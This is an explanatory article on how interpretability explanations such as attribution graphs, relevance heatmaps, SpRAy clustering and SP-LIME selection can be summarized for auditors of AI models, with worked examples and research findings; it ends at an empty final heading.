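# Summarizing thousands of per-input explanations of AI models for human audit

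## What a per-input explanation is and why thousands must be summarized

Modern AI models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose numerical settings are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer. Developers can inspect every number inside a model and still not know why it gave a particular answer. The field of interpretability tries to find out, and many of its tools work on one case at a time. A researcher gives the model an input, records the output, and obtains a per-input explanation, which is an account of how the model got from that input to that output.

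An auditor who advises on whether a company should release or restrict a model has to judge its behaviour across all the inputs that users will send. Interpretability tools can produce thousands of per-input explanations, but nobody has time to read that many, so the auditor has to work from a summary.

The explanations mostly take three forms, which one example can illustrate. A good language model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A heatmap scores each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, by how much it contributed to the output. Here it would probably mark "Dallas" and "capital", but it could not mark "Texas", which is not in the prompt. A text description puts the model's internal state into ordinary language, perhaps as a sentence about a city in Texas. Natural language autoencoders, pairs of language models that turn internal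 activity into text and back, produce such descriptions. A circuit is the subset of the model's internal parts and connections that produces a behaviour. An attribution graph is a circuit for a single prompt, with a number on each connection.

### The Dallas graph

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the Dallas prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They wanted to know whether the model first identifies Texas or has memorized that sentences like this one end in "Austin". They found evidence of both. One route in the graph goes from Dallas to Texas, which combines with "capital" to lead to Austin, and a shortcut skips Texas.

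The nodes of such a graph are components, which are any units inside the model that can appear in an explanation. A component may be a neuron, an attention head (a part that moves information between word positions) or a feature. Researchers obtain features by training a second network under a constraint that keeps most features inactive on any given input. Many features respond to one recognizable concept, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. Neurons can still be useful components in an explanation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the city-state-capital study on Llama 3.1 8B and found small sets of neurons that carry out steps such as mapping a city to its state.

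"Texas" in the Dallas graph is a supernode, a group of features that play the same role on this prompt. The researchers assemble supernodes by hand. In another of their graphs, three features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. That prompt asks for an acronym, so all that matters is that the word begins with D, and the researchers merged the three features into one node. On a different prompt, the same features might belong in separate nodes, which matters when comparing thousands of graphs.

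### How researchers build and prune a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) first trains a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that process each word position separately, using features instead of neurons. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" that is easier to read but only roughly equivalent to the original. In a test on a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement picked the same next token as the original on half of the prompts.

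For any one prompt, the team closes this gap artificially. They add error nodes, which hold whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier position feeds into a later one, and hold them fixed. The attribution score on an edge, which measures the direct effect of one feature on another, is then *a* × *w*, where *a* is the source feature's activity on this prompt and *w* is the strength of its connection to the target. As an invented example, if a Dallas feature has activity 4 and its connection to a Texas feature has strength 0.5, the edge's score is 2. The scores on all the edges into the Texas feature add up to its total input.

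Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so the next step is pruning, which removes the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. The algorithm drops the signs of the scores and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the edges along it. If the matrix *A* holds the rescaled edges and *I* is the identity matrix, the sum over all paths between every pair of nodes is

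*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*.

The algorithm uses *B* to calculate each node's direct and indirect influence on the output. It keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence, then prunes the remaining edges in the same way, with a threshold of about 98%. Typically, one node in ten and one edge in 500 remain.

The team chose these thresholds by hand. On one acronym prompt, lowering the node threshold from 95% to 80% cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55. It also lowered a score for how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for, from 0.87 to 0.70. A single attribution graph is therefore already a summary that loses information, even before anyone combines it with others.

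Some of those losses affect the steps an auditor most needs to see. When Claude refused a scrambled request for malware, Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to its source because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option. It did not show how the model chose 1945, because that step depended on attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

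### Testing an explanation

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the model, which researchers test by intervening on the model and observing what changes. Ablation sets a component's activity to zero or to a neutral value, such as its average over a dataset. Steering scales the activity up or down, sometimes to negative values.

Lindsey and colleagues steered the supernodes of the Dallas graph to negative values one at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", as the graph predicted, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is stronger evidence than the suppression tests because it produced a specific new answer that the two-step account had predicted, whereas damage to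 almost any part of a model might spoil an answer.

The tests are necessary because attribution scores can misstate the size of an effect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives one known cause. When an attention head already places nearly all its weight on one position, gradient-based scores, which measure the output's sensitivity to tiny changes, tend to understate the effect of an ablation. Ameisen and colleagues checked their own graphs on 20 prompts by comparing one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature. The rank correlation was 0.72 (1 would be perfect agreement). That is good enough for finding candidates, but an individual edge still needs its own test.

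For a whole circuit, the usual test is faithfulness: how much of the behaviour survives when the researcher disables everything outside the circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the standard formula

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*G*) − *m*(∅)).

Here *G* is the full model, *C* is the circuit running alone, and ∅ is the "empty" circuit, with every component ablated. The measure *m* is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. Suppose Austin scores 6 points above Sacramento in the full model, 1 point above in the empty circuit, and 5 points above in the circuit alone. Then *f* = (5 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.8, which is about the minimum many researchers require to accept a circuit. The value of *f* can exceed 1 if the circuit's margin is larger than the full model's, for instance because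 the discarded components reduced the margin. It can fall below 0 if the circuit's margin is smaller than the empty circuit's.

Faithfulness is less objective than it looks. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the score depends on how the experimenter carries out the ablation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, noted that researchers often define the measure ad hoc. It therefore computes faithfulness at several circuit sizes and reports two figures, one measuring how well a method finds the parts that help performance and the other measuring how closely the circuit matches the full model, including its faults.

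*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) reports a more worrying result for an audit. It ran four automated circuit-finding methods on fourteen tasks, 1,680 runs in all, and compared pairs of circuits of equal size from the same method. A faithfulness measure based on the model's output probabilities gave the worse circuit the higher score in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. A high score is thus some reason to trust a circuit, but a small difference between two scores does not reliably show which circuit is better.

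### The cost of reading

Reading a graph takes skilled labour. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) says an experienced reader needs about two hours per prompt. Birardi took this figure from a podcast by Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing such graphs, and nobody seems to have timed the work systematically. Anthropic gave a similar estimate when it announced the method in 2025, saying that even prompts of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

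Analyzing 10,000 prompts at two hours each takes 20,000 hours, or ten years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. If only a quarter of the graphs prove useful and the rest take just as long to study, about 15,000 of those hours yield little. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used language models to automate the grouping of nodes into supernodes for roughly 5 to 60 cents a graph, but the auditor would still have 10,000 labelled graphs to read.

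A small sample of prompts can easily miss a rare pathway, a mechanism that shapes the output on only a very small share of inputs. If a pathway acts on one prompt in 1,000, a random sample of 100 prompts misses it about 90% of the time. A sample of 10,000 should contain around ten cases. Reading fewer prompts takes less work, and it may suffice for common behaviour.

Another reason to combine graphs is that a model's general methods tend to emerge only from many related prompts taken together. In a 2025 joint review by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds any two numbers. The review lists merging graphs across prompts as an open problem.

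### Four ways to summarize

A summary can group explanations, average them, select a few, or describe them in words. Most summaries combine these operations, and each operation discards different information.

Grouping puts similar explanations into clusters, so the auditor can look at twenty kinds of case instead of 10,000 cases. This hides the differences between explanations in the same cluster.

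Averaging merges many explanations into one. It is so routine in circuit research that it can be easy to overlook. Rai and colleagues describe how the common methods compute an attribution score for every connection on every example, average each connection's scores over the dataset, and only then select a circuit. A connection that scores 1 on ten prompts out of 10,000 and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.001, so it ranks below a connection that scores 0.01 on every prompt.

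Selecting means keeping a few real explanations. These may be one representative from each cluster, usually the member with the smallest average distance to the others, or the explanations that look most unusual. Patel and colleagues had a language model rate how interesting 1,000 annotated graphs were and passed ten to human reviewers, who found two worth presenting. This is an efficient way to find something interesting, but an auditor would also want to know what was in the other 990 graphs. The method doesn't measure coverage, which is the share of inputs (or of important features) that the chosen explanations account for.

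A person or a language model can summarize a set of explanations by describing in words what they have in common. This kind of summary is the easiest to read but the hardest to check, because a description can be fluent and still go beyond what the underlying scores support.

### Measuring similarity

Grouping explanations requires a measure of how similar two of them are. Cosine similarity treats each explanation as a vector of scores and compares the proportions between the scores, ignoring their overall size. It is the sum of the products of matching scores, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A value of 1 means identical proportions, and 0 means nothing in common. Jaccard similarity compares only which parts are present. It is the number of parts that two explanations share, divided by the number that appear in either.

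The measured similarity between the Dallas and Oakland graphs depends heavily on the choice of parts. If we compare five supernodes from each, "capital" and "say a capital" appear in both. The other three are Dallas, Texas and "say Austin" in one graph, and Oakland, California and "say Sacramento" in the other. Two shared parts out of eight distinct ones give a Jaccard similarity of 0.25. With equal scores on every supernode, the cosine similarity is 0.4. Both values are low, although a person would say that the model does the same thing on both prompts. If the other three parts in each graph are relabeled "city", "state" and "say the answer", both measures rise to 1.

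Once there is a measure, an algorithm can form the clusters. The best-known algorithm is k-means, for which the user picks the number of clusters, *k*. It places *k* centres among the explanations, assigns each explanation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It returns *k* clusters even if the data have no natural groups. The silhouette score helps judge the result. For each explanation, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. Values near 1 mean compact, well-separated clusters, values near 0 mean overlap, and negative values suggest that the explanation is in the wrong cluster.

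Compact clusters do not necessarily reflect what the components do. Birardi grouped the features of five graphs by how they responded to varied prompts, and compared these groups with ones based on cosine similarity. The behavioural groups were less compact, but their members were much more alike in when they became active (0.76 against 0.13 on a similarity scale). The comparison somewhat favours the behavioural method, because it formed its groups from the same kind of evidence that the test measured. Even so, the result suggests that a good silhouette score does not prove that a cluster is a mechanism.

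### The auditor's three questions

An auditor needs to learn three things from a summary: what the model usually does, what it rarely does, and how far to trust the summary itself. Large clusters and averages are well suited to showing usual behavior, provided that the prompts resemble real use. They tend to hide rare behavior, because ten explanations among 10,000 barely move a mean and may never form a cluster. The summary can also be wrong, either because the individual explanations misdescribe the model or because the summary misdescribes the explanations. Ablation and steering can expose the first fault. To check for the second, the auditor has to read explanations that the summary left out and judge whether the summary would have led a reader to expect them.

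## Clustering heatmaps: the image classifier that read a copyright tag

Heatmaps are the easiest explanations to group, because each one is a grid of numbers and a program can compare two grids cell by cell. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used such comparisons to build Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts a dataset's heatmaps into clusters for a person to inspect. They were looking for "Clever Hans" behaviour, named after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was really reading its examiner's body language. A Clever Hans model gets right answers by relying on a cue that happens to appear with them in the data, and it tends to fail where the cue is absent.

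Their main example also involves horses. The team examined two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers on 20 kinds of object. The classifiers were a deep neural network and a Fisher vector model, an older design that computes statistics of small image patches and feeds them to a linear classifier. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with an object above images without it, was almost the same on horses, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model. But while the network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider, many of the Fisher vector model's marked the bottom left of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag.

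The team confirmed the dependence by editing pictures. When they erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognized a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the model classified the car as a horse. Erasing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network. The tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. The test photographs carried it too, so measuring accuracy could not have revealed it.

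The researchers first found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, before they had SpRAy. The horse case therefore tests whether clustering can recover a known fault.

### From heatmaps to a graph

The heatmaps come from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the model's score for "horse" and passes that score back through the model, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

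*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ.

Here *R*ⱼ is the relevance of unit *j*, and *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j*. If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, those inputs receive relevance 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the model's output.

Photographs differ in size and shape, so SpRAy next shrinks every heatmap to the same grid. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 by 20 cells and added up the relevance inside each cell. Grids of 5, 10 and 50 cells a side gave much the same clusters.

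SpRAy then builds a similarity graph in which each heatmap is a node. It links each heatmap to the *k* others most similar to it, where *k* is roughly the logarithm of the number of heatmaps. Linked pairs have weight 1, and all other pairs have weight 0.

The next step, spectral clustering, looks for groups of nodes with many links inside them and few links between them. Put the weights *w*ᵢⱼ in a matrix *W*, and let *D* be the diagonal matrix that holds each node's total weight. The graph Laplacian is *L* = *D* − *W*. Its use becomes clear if we give every heatmap *i* a number *x*ᵢ and compute

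*x*ᵀ*Lx* = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)²,

counting each pair once. This sum is a penalty for giving different numbers to linked heatmaps. An eigenvector of *L* is a list of numbers that *L* only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For an eigenvector of length 1, the eigenvalue equals the penalty. If the graph consists of several unconnected pieces, each piece can have its own number at no penalty, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of pieces.

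Suppose heatmaps 1 and 2 mark the copyright tag, heatmaps 3 and 4 mark the horse, and a link of weight 1 joins the two heatmaps in each pair. The rows of *L* are (1, −1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 0, −1, 1). Two of its eigenvalues are zero, one for each pair. Real groups usually overlap a little, which we can imitate by adding a link between heatmaps 2 and 3.

| Weight of the link between heatmaps 2 and 3 | Eigenvalues of *L* |
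|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.10, 2, 2.10 |
| 1 | 0, 0.59, 2, 3.41 |

With a weak link, the second eigenvalue is tiny but no longer zero, and the jump to the third is large. This jump, called the eigengap, comes after the second eigenvalue, which suggests two clusters. The second eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.9, −0.9, −1), and the signs show which cluster each heatmap belongs to. With a link of weight 1, the four heatmaps form a chain with equal links. The jumps after the second and third eigenvalues are equal, so no gap indicates how many clusters there are.

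With more heatmaps, SpRAy uses several eigenvectors as new coordinates and runs an ordinary clustering algorithm such as k-means on them. Lapuschkin and colleagues also used a version of *L* that adjusts for the number of links at each node, which let them compare classes with different numbers of images.

### What the clusters contained

The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps had clear gaps after the third and fourth. The team inspected four clusters. In one, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other show-jumping scenery. The other two contained the copyright tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape ones.

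The team also clustered the photographs themselves and the neural network's heatmaps. In both cases the largest gap between eigenvalues came after the first, which indicates a single connected group. The tag covers so few pixels that it barely affects how similar two photographs are, but it dominates the heatmaps of a model that depends on it. This is the main reason to cluster explanations instead of inputs.

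A small second eigenvalue means that a graph nearly splits into separate parts, so the researchers used it to rank all 20 classes. For the Fisher vector model, "horse" came first and "boat" second. The boat heatmaps showed that the model recognized boats by the water around them and often counted the boats themselves as evidence against the label. Comparing the two models' accuracy would instead have singled out classes such as birds, dogs and sheep.

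SpRAy's most impressive result was exposing a flaw in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two models. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edges. For an aeroplane in flight, this often produced smooth blue strips at the top and bottom. One cluster of aeroplane heatmaps marked those strips. The team had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the pattern.

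They tested it by changing the padding. Random noise in the padding lowered the aeroplane score more than any other change, and sky-blue padding raised the aeroplane score of pictures that contained no aeroplane. The network relied mostly on the aeroplanes themselves, but the padding effect could cause false alarms in a camera pointed at the sky.

In the aeroplane case, clustering found a fault that human readers had overlooked. Nobody had a complete list of the network's shortcuts, so it is unknown how many faults the clustering missed.

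### Ranking a thousand classes

Reading eigenvalues by eye is manageable for 20 classes but not for ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes and more than a million images. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, automated the ranking. For each class, their version of SpRAy forms several clusterings and scores how well separated the clusters are by comparing the spread between cluster centres with the spread inside the clusters. For example, four heatmaps at positions 0, 2, 10 and 12 on a line might form the clusters {0, 2} and {10, 12}, with centres at 1 and 11 and an overall mean of 6. The squared distances from the centres to the mean add up to 50, and those from the members to their own centres add up to 4, a ratio of 12.5. If the second cluster were {2, 4}, the ratio would be only 0.5. The class's separability score, τ, is the average of such scores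 (after normalization) over all the clusterings.

The team tested SpRAy on known shortcuts by planting them in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In each of ten versions of the dataset, they coloured about 20% of the images of one digit and left the rest white. They trained a model on each version and then coloured every test image. A model that had learned to associate the colour with its digit would now classify every image as that digit. SpRAy separated the coloured images clearly for six of the ten digits. Some of the other models had barely learned the shortcut, so SpRAy had little to detect. The model for the digit 8 often misclassified other coloured digits as 8, which shows it had learned the shortcut, yet its separability score was close to zero. SpRAy can therefore miss a shortcut that affects a fifth of a class and changes the model's predictions.

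On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues inspected the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones, and judged for themselves whether each contained a suspicious artefact. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign of an artefact, and the paper calls a high score an "excellent indicator". In the other two samples the score did little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained artefacts. The random sample matters more to an auditor because it suggests that the ranking is a reasonable guide to where to look first, but a poor basis for declaring a class clean.

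The high-ranking clusters were often easy to recognize. One contained near-identical renderings of a laptop on a white background. Another contained images of garbage trucks with the same watermark. In the class "stole", a kind of shawl, the heatmaps in one cluster highlighted the heads of shop mannequins. Two watermarks appeared in images from the class "carton", and one of them also appeared in other classes.

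A recognizable artefact may have little effect on the model. When the team added artefacts to all the validation images, a jigsaw-puzzle pattern made accuracy collapse, but the garbage-truck watermark made little difference. Without that test, an auditor reading the clusters might have treated the two as equally serious.

### Where an artefact sits, and what it means

SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it depends on artefacts appearing in similar places. If two heatmaps each have all their relevance in a single, different cell, the distance between the heatmaps is the same whether those cells are neighbours or in opposite corners. Shrinking the heatmaps helps with small shifts, because nearby pixels fall into the same cell, but it cannot match a tag at the bottom left with one at the top right. This is presumably why the horse analysis put one copyright tag into two clusters, since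 portrait and landscape photographs have different proportions and the tag lands in different cells of a square grid. An artefact that could appear anywhere might form no cluster at all. Conversely, two unrelated objects in the same corner can produce similar heatmaps.

One remedy is to cluster attribution scores from inside the network. Units in the deeper layers of an image classifier tend to respond to whole objects or textures, and less to exact positions. Anders and colleagues computed scores at several depths and found that the best depth varied with the artefact. The laptop renderings and a grey border with a watermark on pictures of mountain bikes, both simple patterns in fixed places, stood out most at the input. For "swimming trunks", the clusters separated best at an intermediate layer.

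The swimming-trunks class also shows why a person still has to interpret the clusters. The researchers divided it into 32 clusters and ranked them by how much the separability score fell when they left each one out. The top two contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained men's upper bodies, which the researchers considered a Clever Hans cue because a bare chest is not part of the swimming trunks. The scores did not distinguish this cluster from the two harmless ones above it. Whether a cue is acceptable also depends on the model's purpose. For example, water is a useful cue for boats in holiday photographs but a bad one if the model has to recognize boats in a dry dock.

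### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender (2026) ran the most demanding test of SpRAy so far, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They trained classifiers on five small image datasets with known shortcuts and checked whether SpRAy could identify the images that contained the shortcut. They clustered scores from concept relevance propagation instead of pixel heatmaps. This method sends relevance back only through chosen channels of a layer, each of which may represent a concept such as "mouth" or "watermark".

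The researchers made two versions of four of the five datasets, with 1,000 images in each version. In the simplest dataset, Squares, the model has to say whether a small square is dark or bright, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. In the symmetric version, 98% of the dark squares had a bright background and 98% of the bright squares had a dark one, which left ten exceptions in each class of 500. In the asymmetric version, the dark squares were split evenly between the two backgrounds, and only the bright squares had a lopsided split, again with ten exceptions. The fifth dataset, Follicles, was too small to resample, so it kept its natural proportions.

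The shortcuts misled the model, as intended. On symmetric Squares, the uncorrected model was right on 97.5% of the validation images, which had the same bias as the training data. On a test set with equal numbers of every combination, it was right on 51.1%, about as good as guessing.

| Dataset | What the model should judge | Shortcut | Where SpRAy gave usable labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | Both versions |
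| CelebA Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | Opacity of a watermark | Symmetric version only |
| CelebA Blond | Whether a person is blond | Gender | Neither version |
| Camelyon17 | Whether tissue contains cancer | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | Asymmetric version only |
| Follicles | Maturity of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | The only version |

Labels could be inaccurate and still count as "usable." They were nearly perfect on Squares, but on CelebA Smiling, SpRAy flagged 30 unsmiling faces as having the unusual, more opaque watermark, and only six of them did. This was a surprisingly poor result for a method best known for detecting a copyright tag. One difference is that every face in the new dataset had a watermark, and only its opacity varied.

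Delzer and Bender attribute the failures both to complicated shortcuts and to the small number of exceptions. Their results support the first explanation better than the second. On Squares, SpRAy labelled the images almost perfectly whether the shortcut split a class evenly or left only ten exceptions. In the Camelyon17 class with ten exceptions, SpRAy picked out 11 images, nine of which were exceptions. In the class with an even split, it labelled only about two thirds of the images correctly, where random guessing would get half. On CelebA Smiling, it produced usable labels only in the version where exceptions were rare in both classes. The study did not vary the share of affected images step by step, so it cannot show how rare exceptions must be before rarity alone makes the method fail.

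SpRAy is still likely to have trouble with very small groups. If it links each heatmap to its nine nearest neighbours, a shortcut that appears in only five heatmaps cannot form a separate piece of the graph, because each of the five can link to only four others in the group and must link to at least five heatmaps outside it.

The researchers also tested how useful the labels were for repairing the models. They knew of no broadly applicable alternative to SpRAy except labelling by hand, so they compared its labels with the true ones. On Follicles, three of the four repair methods they tried that need labels did worse with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones. RR-ClArC, one of the three, penalizes a model for being sensitive to the shortcut. It raised average accuracy across the four combinations of class and shortcut from 72.5% to 79.8% with true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's.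 P-ClArC, an earlier method from Anders and colleagues that removes the shortcut's direction from the model's internal activity, was more robust. It improved on the uncorrected model in all five versions for which SpRAy gave usable labels.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the best repair method overall, did not need these labels. It alters images until the model changes its answer, then has a teacher check whether the correct answer has really changed. If it has not, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. It reached the highest average accuracy on six of the nine dataset versions, even when the other methods had true labels. It needs a reliable teacher, and the study used a model trained on unbiased data in place of a human expert. Small differences between the methods mean little, because most validation sets contained only two images from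 each rare group, too few to choose reliably between candidate models.

For an audit, how much human help SpRAy needed may matter more than its error rate. K-means and similar clustering algorithms almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions, looked for groups and drew the boundaries by hand. They also had to try different layers of the network. An intermediate layer worked best for Squares, and one of the last two layers worked best for the other datasets. How clear the individual heatmaps looked did not predict how well they would cluster. The researchers knew throughout which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could reproduce their results.

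Sometimes the clusters reflected something else. On Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that covered part of some pictures from one hospital. On CelebA Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted these groupings as failures because they did not match the planted shortcuts, but an auditor might consider them discoveries. The bar appeared in only one of the two classes, so the model could have learned to use it. Delzer and Bender left open whether it did, but adding the bar to other images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag, would test this directly.

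## Choosing a few explanations to stand for all: SP-LIME and ExplainReduce

Clustering gives an auditor groups of explanations, but someone still has to work out what each group means, and Delzer and Bender even had to draw the groups by hand. Another approach starts with the number of explanations the auditor has time to read. If that number is ten, an algorithm can search for the ten that together show the most about the model. The selection depends on how the algorithm measures how much a set of explanations shows.

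In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed SP-LIME, an early and influential method. It builds on LIME, their technique for explaining a single output of any classifier without looking inside it. To explain how a classifier labelled a document, LIME deletes random words, runs the classifier on thousands of these altered copies, and fits a linear formula to the results, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. The formula assigns weights to only a few words (six or ten in most of their experiments). It approximates the classifier near that one document and may be badly wrong elsewhere.

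### How SP-LIME picks

SP-LIME puts the explanations in a matrix *W* with a row for each document and a column for each word. The entry *W*ᵢⱼ is the size of word *j*'s weight in the explanation of document *i*, ignoring its sign. The importance of a word is the square root of its column total:

*I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ).

The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of them. Each word counts once, so an explanation containing only words the reader has already seen adds no coverage.

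Comparing every possible set soon becomes impractical, since there are about 75 million ways to choose five explanations from 100. SP-LIME instead uses a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the explanation that raises coverage the most until it reaches the reading budget.

In this invented example, a classifier has to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using four posts from an online forum. "Posting" and "Host" come from the message headers, and "Smith" is the name of someone who posts on the forum.

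| | God | Posting | church | Host | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Post 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Post 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Post 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Importance | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the auditor can read two explanations. Post 1 covers "God" and "Posting", together worth 6, while posts 2 and 3 are worth 5 each and post 4 is worth 1, so the algorithm takes post 1 first. Post 2 would now add only "church" and post 3 only "Host", each worth 2. The algorithm takes one of them and finishes with a coverage of 8, although posts 2 and 3 together would have covered 10.

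The greedy choice can never fall too far short of the best possible selection, because coverage is submodular. This means that the more explanations the set already contains, the less a new one can add. Post 2 would have added 5 to an empty set, but it added only 2 after post 1.

To see why this gives a guarantee, let *C*\* be the coverage of the best possible set of *B* explanations, and let *c* be the greedy set's coverage so far. Adding the whole best set would raise coverage by at least *C*\* − *c*. By diminishing returns, adding each of its *B* members separately would give gains that total at least as much, so at least one member would gain (*C*\* − *c*)/*B* or more. The greedy choice gains at least as much as that member. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/*B* of the remaining gap, and after *B* steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/*B*)ᴮ *C*\*. This is less than *C*\*/*e*,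 where *e* is about 2.718, so the greedy set reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best coverage. For two explanations the bound is 75%, and the example reached 80%.

The guarantee only compares the greedy algorithm's set with other sets of the same size. If no five explanations cover much of what a model does, the five that the algorithm picks won't either.

### What happens to rare features

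An auditor might most want to see Post 4, because the classifier labelled it entirely by its author's name, but it comes last in the example. This ordering is typical because a word's importance is the square root of its total weight across all explanations. A word with weight 1 in 2,500 explanations has an importance of 50, compared with 1 for a word that has weight 1 in a single explanation. The algorithm will pick an explanation to cover the rarer word only after it has covered the more common ones.

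SP-LIME still gives rare features more relative weight than averaging does. In the earlier example of a connection that is strong on ten prompts and one that is weak on all 10,000, the means differ by a factor of ten, but the importances differ by a factor of about three (3.2 and 10). The common connection also stops affecting later choices once a chosen explanation contains it. With a large enough budget, the algorithm would cover every rare feature, but ten explanations of ten words each can show at most 100 words.

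A feature can also count as covered when the reader has learned little about it, because any weight above zero in a chosen explanation is enough, however small. The matrix ignores signs and context, so a word that the classifier uses in two different ways needs to appear only once to count as covered.

### Whether picked explanations help people

Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME by asking people to choose the better of two classifiers. Both sorted posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. One classifier had learned from the original posts, which contained many misleading cues. The word "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The other had learned from posts after the researchers removed many of these cues.

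On held-out posts from the same collection, the original classifier scored 94.0% and the cleaned one 88.6%. On a new set of web pages about the two subjects, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned one 69.0%, so anyone who relied on the usual test accuracy would have chosen the classifier that did worse on the new pages.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with no expertise in machine learning. They compared the two classifiers' explanations for six documents, with up to six words in each explanation. Some saw documents the pick algorithm chose, and others saw random ones. The researchers also compared LIME with a simpler explanation method, so there were four settings with 100 people each. People generally chose the better classifier in all four, but those who saw the algorithm's choices did much better than those who saw random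 documents.

This is good evidence that selection helps readers notice a common fault, but not much evidence about rare ones, because if "Posting" were as frequent as in the training data, six random documents would include at least one containing it about 77% of the time. In a related experiment with simulated readers, SP-LIME's advantage over random choice was especially large when they saw only a few explanations.

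In a second experiment, workers marked words that the original classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds, workers who saw explanations picked by SP-LIME had removed 200 words on average, compared with 157 for those who saw random ones, and their classifiers did better on the new web pages.

In the paper's husky experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. After the students saw explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment did not involve selection, but it shows that a few explanations can change whether people trust a model, at least when the fault is visible in the examples shown.

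### Merging explanations into global scores

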